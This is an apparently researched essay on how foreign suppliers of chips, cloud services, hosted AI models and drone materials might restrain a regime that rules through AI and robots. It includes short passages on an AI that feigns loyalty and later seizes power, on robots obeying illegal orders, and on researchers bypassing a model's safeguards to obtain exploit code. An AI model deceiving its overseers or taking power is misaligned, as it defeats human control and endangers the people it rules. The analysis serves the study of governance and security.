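# Imported chips, computing power and spare parts as a foreign lever over a state ruled through AI

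## Ruling through machines, and where the machines come from

Automated rule is the control of a state's population and territory mainly by AI systems, drones and robots instead of human soldiers, police and officials. No fully automated regime exists. Governments already use face-recognition cameras, armed drones and software that flags suspects, but people still run these tools and act on their output. Claims about automated rule therefore rest on indirect evidence: failure records from data centres, the history of embargoes and export controls, cases where companies withdrew a service, and models with stated assumptions.

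Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. Conscripts, police officers, tax clerks and prison guards can desert, strike, leak or go slow, and a ruler whom enough of them abandon at once usually falls. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that AI could remove this check. Even dictators need people to staff the army, the ministries and the economy, and this spreads power through society. AI systems able to do all these jobs would end that reliance. Developers could build them to follow one person's orders, and that person would no longer have to win anyone over. Strikes would lose much of their force because AI systems could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the takeover.

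This can happen without a plot from the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads a military to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to respect both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, and in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

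Forethought's argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, weapons development and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. In April 2025 it judged these abilities to be far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. It cites a rough estimate by Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. It also warns that an AI system that only appears to share a ruler's aims might help with a coup and later take power itself.

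Suppose a ruler manages to replace the country's own soldiers with machines and no longer needs their consent. The machines depend on chips, software and parts that mostly come from abroad. Does the ruler now need the consent of foreign suppliers instead? Here, *regime* means the ruler or small group that governs by automated rule, and a *supplier state* is a state with legal power over firms that make or run something the regime needs.

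A chipmaker's refusal to sell weakens a regime more slowly than a soldier's refusal to obey. A ruler loses the use of a battalion the day it stays in its barracks, but chips already in the country keep running after sales stop, so the regime is affected only as they wear out or as it tries to expand. A foreign company that runs a service remotely can end it much faster. Soldiers may refuse because they have family in the crowd, whereas a foreign government acts on its own interests, which may include keeping the regime in place.

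### What automated rule consists of

For example, when a crowd gathers in a square, sensors register it through cameras, microphones and phone records. Networks carry the signals to a data centre, a building full of specialised computers, where AI models identify faces, estimate what the crowd will do and choose a response. The networks then carry instructions to drones and ground robots, which watch, block, chase or shoot. The whole system also depends on electric power and repair, which are less visible.

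Losing some of these parts does more damage than losing others. A few broken cameras leave blind spots, but if the only data centre that runs the models fails, everything that depends on its instructions stops or falls back on whatever onboard software it has.

Of the things a regime needs to run AI, electricity is the one it is most likely to have at home. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Ten thousand of them would draw about ten megawatts before cooling, which most national grids can supply. Getting the electricity to a particular site may be harder. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a country can have enough electricity overall and still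 lack the substations and lines to deliver it where it is needed. Repairs require spare parts, many of them foreign, and skilled technicians. Until robots can do repairs too, these technicians are one group at home who could still refuse to do the regime's work.

### From chip design to data centre

The computers in an AI data centre run on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips have circuits suited to the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three steps in producing a chip: design, fabrication and packaging. Assemblers then fit the chips into devices, the devices into servers and the servers into data-centre racks.

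The American company Nvidia leads in chip design. By Epoch AI's count, it had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025, and its chips accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, relies on analysts' estimates and puts the leading firm's share of accelerators at about 86%. The gap is probably because Epoch AI includes the TPUs that Google designs mainly for its own data centres. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

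Engineers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for it. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put their combined share at over 85%, while Akimitsu puts the top three firms' share at 74%.

The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. For advanced chips, the fab nearly always belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which controls about 90% of advanced fabrication by Epoch AI's estimate. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC a lower share, 72.5%, because it covers all contract chipmaking, including older processes. Samsung came second on that measure with 5.9%, and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its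 plants are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor and are the most expensive component of the finished chip. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix held 50% of the HBM market, down from 64% a year earlier, while Samsung held 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate that the investment bank Bernstein made from Korean export statistics, reported in Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). The same three firms were the only suppliers listed throughout this period.

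Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does about 90% of it. Packaging and memory were the stages of chip production with the tightest supply in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of advanced processors. It also estimates that TSMC makes the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly eight weeks before. If a fab stopped work, chips already in production could keep arriving for months unless someone blocked the shipments.

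Server assembly is spread across more firms, including contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta and brands such as Dell and Supermicro, so a buyer turned away by one can try another. Ownership of the finished machines is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

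Akimitsu compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Where only the leading firm's share is available, its square gives a minimum score. The two table entries marked "at least" are minimums calculated this way from Epoch AI's share figures.

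| Stage | Leading firms | Home of those firms | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google | United States | at least 4,350 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | about 10,000 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | at least 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 4,174 |
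| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 1,410 |

The third column matters more to a regime than the fourth. Cloud services look competitive when measured by firm, but the three leaders are all subject to the US government, so a customer in dispute with Washington gains little by switching among them. Akimitsu found the same difference among developers of leading AI models, where the index is near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country.

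A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few producers that a buyer they refuse cannot soon find another supplier. A high market share does not by itself create one. A customer without Nvidia chips could run many of the same models on AMD's, but a chipmaker without ASML has no other source of EUV machines. Losing access to an input can do more harm than a rise in its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ%. Akimitsu applies this to gallium, a metal that accounts for a tiny part of the cost of the chips that need it. China produces about 99% of the primary supply. Even a steep price rise would hardly change what those chips cost, but nobody could make them without gallium. A regime short of accelerators is in a similar position, because offering more money helps only if someone is willing to sell.

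### From magnet to drone

A small drone is much simpler. It has a frame, electric motors with a controller for each, a battery, a camera, a radio, a satellite-navigation receiver and a flight computer. A drone that must recognise targets without help from the ground also carries a compact AI processor. Most of these chips are cheaper and less advanced than a data-centre accelerator, and more factories can make them.

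The main chokepoints are the materials and the assembly of finished drones. Small, powerful motors use rare-earth magnets, and lithium-ion batteries use graphite. China processes 90% of the world's rare earths and 93% of its graphite, according to figures compiled by Akimitsu, which cover all uses of these materials, not just drones. DJI, the largest maker of small civilian drones, is also Chinese. Ground robots need the same kinds of motors and batteries.

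A regime would thus depend on two sets of suppliers. The accelerators that run its models come through the United States and its partners, while the moving machines, or the materials in them, come largely through China. These suppliers are rivals, so if one cuts the regime off, the other may be willing to help, but it may be unable to replace the equipment the regime has lost access to.

### Training and inference

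The number of accelerators a regime must import depends on whether it trains AI models or only runs them. In training, computers pass enormous quantities of data through a model for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to Epoch AI, frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips for this. Inference, which means running the finished model, for instance to match a face or plan a patrol, takes far fewer chips per copy, and small models can run on a single chip.

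A regime can skip training by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No foreign company can take back a copy stored on the regime's own disks. Such models are widely used. Chinese ones drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, though Akimitsu cautions that a single platform does not capture all use. Marciniak argues that open weights, smaller models and cheaper inference lower the barriers to entry without removing the need for advanced chips. A regime that copies a model therefore still needs hardware that it cannot copy.

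The hardware does not need to be new. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Developers move on because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. The old chips still run, and a regime that values control over lower electricity costs could keep using them.

Training happens once, however, while inference continues for as long as the model is in use. A model used to monitor a city has to run day and night, and the computing load grows with the number of people and cameras. The AI workforces in Forethought's argument run to millions of copies. A regime that needed anything like that number would need a great many chips, even if each copy needed few.

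### Three kinds of regime

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data. All other countries share the remaining 18%. A regime's exposure to foreign suppliers would depend heavily on where it arose, and three cases cover most of the range.

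A *producer regime* rules a country that makes much of the supply chain. Only the United States and China come close today, though this is not a forecast that either will have such a regime. A ruler in Washington would have legal power over Nvidia, the main design-software firms and the largest cloud companies. Other states would depend on that ruler more than the ruler depended on them, although new accelerators would still require Taiwanese fabs, Dutch machines and Korean memory. A ruler in Beijing would have the minerals, the drones and a modest domestic supply of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate comes from a model of how chips flow through each economy and covers far more than AI.

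A *rich importer* has money and electricity but makes almost nothing in the supply chain. An energy exporter with a small population would be one example. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, so ten thousand would cost about $340 million, which such a state can easily afford. But it cannot compel anyone to sell. It may not even own the computers on its soil, since a foreign cloud company can build a data centre there and keep both ownership and the passwords.

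A *poor importer* has neither the industry nor the money. It would probably buy cameras, drones and policing software as a finished package, and rent its computing abroad or take it as aid. Even in quiet times it is last in line for supplies, behind the four American firms that took nearly all the memory and packaging in 2025. It may also depend on a single patron, which could switch off much of the system but may have paid for it to keep the ruler in office.

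## When dependence on imports becomes a lever

A state depends on an import if it needs the good and cannot make enough of it at home. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how such dependence gives other states power. He wrote the book after Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours. Liu and Yang explain in *International Power* (2025) that every sovereign state can interrupt trade, or threaten to, because it controls its borders and has authority over its own firms. Trade can benefit both sides and still leave one exposed, because one may lose far more than the other if trade stops.

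Adam Smith thought that free trade would run through so many small channels that nobody need worry about losing one. Hirschman was less confident, according to *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025). The Herfindahl-Hirschman index began as his measure of how concentrated a country's trade was.

Dependence on an import often gives nobody power over the importer. A regime could not rule automatically without AI models, and most states cannot train a leading one. But Akimitsu found about a dozen providers sharing the market for leading models, and there are open-weight models as well. There is no chokepoint, because a regime refused by one developer can go to another.

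A chokepoint may be useless to the state that controls it. A lever is a dependence that a supplier state can use, in time and without unacceptable losses, to change what a regime does or can do. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how about 300 cables came to carry 97% of intercontinental internet traffic, while a few American companies came to handle a huge share of the world's data. Yet the United States did not use this chokepoint to shut other countries out. It had few legal means of forcing technology companies to do this, and successive administrations believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American business. The United States even included exceptions for communication technology in its sanctions on Iran.

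Farrell and Newman argue that to exploit a network hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it and the laws and agencies to make its operators obey. A state with both can cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") and read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch everyone). The United States had the means to watch internet traffic but not to exclude other states from the internet. A supplier state that hosted a regime's computing might likewise learn a good deal about the regime, even if it never cut off the service.

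Farrell and Newman's example of a working lever is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, barred SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list. Iran's negotiators later made lifting the ban a top priority, and the nuclear deal of 2015 included it. Other sanctions were in force at the same time, so the deal cannot be attributed to the SWIFT ban alone.

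Farrell and Newman think neither side could easily have done this alone, because the EU was too divided to act without American pressure and the United States would have struggled against united European opposition. But in 2018 Washington threatened SWIFT again, and SWIFT removed key Iranian banks even though the EU objected. The United States may therefore have needed Europe's consent less than the earlier episode suggested.

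### Six premises

The claim that foreign suppliers could restrain or topple a regime rests on six premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The regime needs the good. The evidence has to come from models of how many accelerators, drones and robots it would take to control a population.
2. Few producers can supply it. Market shares and customs records measure this directly, so it is the best documented of the six.
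3. Those producers, or the states with power over them, can act together. The evidence is the history of sanctions and embargoes, including leaky ones such as CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc.
4. The loss bites before the regime finds a substitute. Failure records from data centres and cases of withdrawn services help to show how soon it bites. Past embargoes show how soon a determined buyer finds another source.
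5. The supplier states can bear the cost. Economists can estimate lost sales from past export controls, but how much loss a government will accept is a political judgement.
6. The regime would rather yield, or would fail if it did not. The record of past sanctions is the main evidence, and it comes from rulers who still relied on human soldiers and officials.

The argument holds only if all six are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 26% chance of holding.

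Suppliers can act together even when they do not all want the same thing. Maggiori (2026) gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company that relies on American suppliers. That reliance lets the US government press ASML to stop selling to Chinese customers such as SMIC by threatening to apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Washington thus gains influence over a chokepoint in another country. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, point out that foreign banks under similar pressure comply with American sanctions, giving up business that is legal at home because their American business is worth more to them.

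Some scholars doubt that chokepoints last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as competitors filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that newcomers tend to join the hub others already use, so the imbalance persists for the short to medium term. They accept that networks may change in the longer run, and that their argument does not cover goods with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. Cameras and drone frames look more like such goods than like a payment network.

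### How much a cut-off hurts

Clayton and colleagues model a country that imports many goods and faces a threat to cut off some of them. The damage is

loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

where Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on the threatened goods and σ measures how easily other goods can replace them. β is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how quickly the returns to extra inputs fall. The loss is the drop in the logarithm of consumption. The formula holds for σ above 1. At 1 or below, production stops if even one input is missing.

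Suppose β is close to 1 and the threatened goods make up a tenth of spending. Losing them cuts consumption by about 2.6% if they are easy to replace (σ = 5), but by about 19% if they are hard to replace (σ = 1.5). Accelerators would be near the second case at first. Over several years, a regime might redesign its systems, find smugglers or build factories, which would in effect raise σ.

The same logarithm applies to a single input that comes from several sources, with Ω as the share that the threatening states control. The logarithm is 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% adds as much power as going from zero to 90%. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying the sources of a few key inputs. By this measure, a regime that got 10% of its accelerators from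 outside the coalition would suffer half as much damage as one that got 1%.

In this model the government cares about what its people consume, but a ruler who no longer needs soldiers or workers has less reason to care. Sanctions often make a population or an elite poorer in the hope that they will press the ruler to change course. Under automated rule that pressure would probably count for much less, so a supplier state would have to target the machines or the revenue that pays for them.

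It could do this by combining several threats. Clayton and colleagues argue that great powers get much of their strength from such joint threats, such as blocking semiconductors and access to dollar finance at once. A coalition could also refuse to buy a rich importer's oil and gas, but this works only if other buyers are scarce. Western sanctions on Russian energy after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine did less damage because China and India kept buying. The coalition might threaten to withdraw aid from a poor importer. In the model, the same sum of aid matters more to a poorer country, but only if no one else will provide it. During the Cold War, the United States withdrew funding for Egypt's Aswan dam, and President Nasser moved closer to the Soviet Union.

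### Compelling a ruler and weakening one

A supplier state can try to compel a ruler to change a decision by threatening a loss. It can also try to weaken the regime by taking away its capacity, whatever the ruler decides.

The United States used financial pressure to compel Britain to withdraw from the Suez Canal in the 1950s. British troops had occupied the canal while speculators were attacking the pound. The United States threatened to withhold the financial support Britain needed to defend its currency, and Britain agreed to withdraw. The sanctions on Russian energy were meant mainly to weaken Russia. The coalition imposing them wanted to reduce the money available for the war, even if the Kremlin made no concession.

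A threat to cut off supplies can compel a ruler only if the ruler expects the supplier to carry it out, even though the supplier would also lose money. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a powerful state has a reason to follow through, because other governments would take its next threat less seriously if it backed down. The ruler also has to expect supplies to continue after giving way. If the chips will stop coming in any case, the ruler gains nothing by conceding.

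Weakening a regime requires no decision from its ruler, but it can bring the regime down only if working hardware falls below the sufficiency threshold. This is the smallest amount with which the regime can keep control. A regime that owns three times that amount can lose half its machines and still rule, though it might have to watch fewer streets or answer unrest more slowly.

A supplier state may have to choose between winning a concession and wearing down the importing state's capacity. To win a concession, it must be ready to resume deliveries, which would rebuild that capacity.

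### Why a ruler may refuse to step down

In Clayton and colleagues' model, a government refuses any demand that would hurt it more than the threatened punishment, so a stronger threat can secure a larger concession. A demand to abdicate is a special case because a ruler who expects death or prison after losing power has almost nothing more to lose by refusing.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ruler values secure rule at 100 and death or prison at 0. If refusing a demand leads to a cut-off, the ruler has a 60% chance of staying in power, in a poorer and less secure state worth 80, so refusing is worth 0.6 × 80, or 48. The ruler gains by accepting any demand that leaves a position worth more than 48, which might include releasing prisoners or calling off an attack on a neighbour. Abdication followed by prison is worth 0, so the ruler would refuse it even if the chance of staying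 in power fell to 1%, when refusing would still be worth 0.8.

If the ruler in this example were offered safe exile worth 50, they would narrowly prefer it to fighting on. But they would have to rely on the promise of safety for the rest of their life, and a later government might hand a former dictator over to a court. The case for expecting refusal depends on these incentives, so it does not apply to a ruler who expects a comfortable retirement.

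Even a small demand can look dangerous to a ruler who expects more to follow. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that when two governments expect further conflict, the target of sanctions worries that conceding now will weaken its position in the next dispute and make it look easy to pressure. It therefore resists sanctions that would move an ally, which worries less about this and concedes more. But governments are readier to sanction adversaries than allies, so they often use sanctions where they are least likely to gain much.

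Suez fits Drezner's account, since Britain was an American ally and expected to remain one. A regime at odds with its suppliers would instead expect further conflict. Suppose the suppliers demand that inspectors count its accelerators. The visit itself would do the regime little harm, but the suppliers would learn how large its reserves are and how long a cut-off would have to last, so the regime might well refuse.

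A regime may also be better prepared for pressure from an adversary than from a friendly supplier. Liu and Yang find that when relations between countries worsen, they adjust their trade to build up power before future disputes. A regime could do the same by buying spare accelerators while it still can, or by making its suppliers depend on its own exports. These preparations may weaken the lever for the states that most want to use it. A friendly supplier would probably have a stronger lever but less desire to use it.

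### Minutes, months and years

How soon a cut-off takes effect depends on what the supplier withholds.

| What the supplier withholds | Examples | When the regime feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | rented computing, hosted models, communication links | minutes to days |
| Updates | new model versions, security fixes, maps | months |
| Hardware | accelerators, memory, motors, batteries | years |

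A company can cut off a regime's access to computing power by changing permissions on computers it controls. Such a loss can be sudden. In 2008, a ship's anchor accidentally cut two cables off Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. If the regime can't get updates, the software already on its machines keeps running, but security flaws remain open and its models fall behind those of its opponents. If it can't get new hardware, it notices little until enough of its existing machines have failed.

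Access is the most useful of the three for compelling a ruler, because the supplier can cut it off at once and restore it just as quickly in return for a concession. Withholding hardware takes longer to have an effect, and resuming supply is also slow, since a chipmaker needs months to fill a new order. But even an immediate loss may not bring a quick concession. Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT in March 2012, and the nuclear deal came more than three years later. A regime that lost the models directing its police might not last that long, but if it did, it would have time to look for replacements.

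Access is also the easiest lever for a regime to escape in advance, because a regime that can still buy hardware can move its models onto its own computers before any dispute begins. States have often looked for alternatives when another state controlled a network they relied on. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications that international trade depended on, and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless, according to Farrell and Newman, who draw on the historian Heidi Tworek. After the United States threatened SWIFT in 2018, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels independent of the United States. A supplier state that threatens to end access may get one concession and then lose the lever.

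The threat of a distant loss puts little pressure on a ruler. A ruler who faces a 20% chance each year of losing power for some other reason has only a 33% chance of still ruling in five years. A shortage that begins then would matter to the ruler about a third as much as the same shortage today, even if the ruler were certain it would come. A cut-off of hardware is therefore more likely to weaken a regime than to change its ruler's mind. To bring the regime below its sufficiency threshold, the supplier states would have to keep the cut-off in place until enough machines had failed, which might take longer than their governments stayed in office.

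## Cloud services, hosted models and updates that can be withdrawn

A government that rents computing power gets an account on machines that someone else runs. Suppose its police want to search a day of camera footage for one face. Their program contacts the cloud company and presents a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. The company's software checks the key, reserves a share of a computer, connects the disks that hold the footage and starts billing. If an engineer at the company deletes the key, the next request fails. The engineer can also stop running jobs and lock the disks. Cloud companies routinely do this to customers who stop paying, and they could use the same tools against a regime.

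A government that uses a hosted model holds even less. It sends text or images to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the model's weights (its parameters) never leave those servers. If the developer stops providing the service, the government has nothing to run. It also may not know which of its systems will fail. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that internal tools and autonomous agents may call a hosted model without anyone logging in.

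Encryption can stop the cloud company from reading a customer's files, but the company can still refuse to hand them over. Having the data centre at home does not help much either if a foreign company runs it. Soldiers could seize the building, but by then the company might have locked the machines from abroad and deleted the keys that decrypt the disks. The regime would still have the accelerators it had been renting, and unless the chips have switch-off features of their own, technicians could install fresh software and put them back to work.

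### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

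Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An email address, a payment card and a rough location do not prove citizenship. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

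It was not clear that the law allowed this. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software does not count as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was insufficient. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. But Anthropic had obeyed it the same evening, so the legal doubts did not delay the cut-off.

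The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have used another model, at least for this task.

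Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task, usually with no remedy under their contracts. But the models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have depended heavily on them. Losing a model would be more disruptive for a police force that had run its patrols on it for years.

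On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

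A supplier state can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening, with one letter. Withdrawing it from only some users proved much harder, and even the limited exemption for trusted partners took two weeks. Cutting off one regime would be easier, because the developer could close that regime's accounts and leave the rest open. If the regime then bought access through front companies, the developer would again have to work out who its customers really were.

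The directive mostly harmed Americans and their allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight, and a French presidential candidate called the shutdown a wake-up call. According to figures Nolan cites, the EU gets more than 70% of its cloud computing from outside. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the shutdown as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Rozenshtein thought Washington wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The directive therefore harmed the supplier state enough to matter within days.

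The June case is weaker evidence about how a regime would respond, because the concessions came from Anthropic, an American company that could not sell its best product. The directive was not aimed at any army or police force, and Washington demanded nothing from a foreign government. A ruler fighting to stay in power could hold out for more than 18 days and use the time to switch to another model.

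The supplier of a hosted model can also monitor how it is used. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to detect attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A regime that planned its policing with such a model would leave a month's record of its requests with a company that has promised to report malicious activity to Washington. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. It might be more useful to a supplier state than the power to end the service, and using that power would end the monitoring.

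### Two withdrawals by Microsoft

Microsoft has withdrawn some of its services from a military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company already faced protests from employees over its work for the Israeli military. It opened a review, and on 25 September it said it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

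By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. The *Guardian* reported that it transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and the paper's sources said it planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. A single link carrying 100 gigabits a second could move that much in about seven and a half days. The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cut-off, which was ample time for a customer with a fast connection and somewhere to send its files.

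Microsoft's engineers could have closed the accounts on the day the article appeared, but the company waited for an investigation before deciding. Microsoft said that it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A cloud company that does not look at customer content learns much less about its customers than the panopticon effect suggests.

The company made the decision under pressure from journalists and staff, and the US government had not asked for it. Rulers who replace their soldiers with rented machines may thus acquire a new group of people who can refuse them, the employees of a foreign firm. This check is weak because the employees cannot stop a rival firm from taking the business, and a government that wants the regime to survive can encourage one to do so.

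In a second case, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Microsoft has offices, staff and many customers in India, which gave it a reason to settle. A regime could put the same kind of pressure on a supplier, and might arrest its local staff without going to court first.

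Suppliers sometimes promise to resist such orders. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Microsoft told European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. A lawsuit might eventually reverse an order, but the customer would be without the service in the meantime unless a judge blocked the order before it took effect.

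### Renting in a third country

A regime that American companies refuse to serve could rent American chips from someone else, as Chinese firms did for years in Southeast Asian data centres. The United States already required a licence to export advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, wherever it operated, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet.

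In November 2026 the bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule to close this gap. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

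The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work as one system count together, which stops an owner from avoiding the threshold by spreading a large customer's work across small buildings. The rule also applies if an owner bought its chips for permitted customers and later lets restricted ones use them. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but many American-owned projects are exempt.

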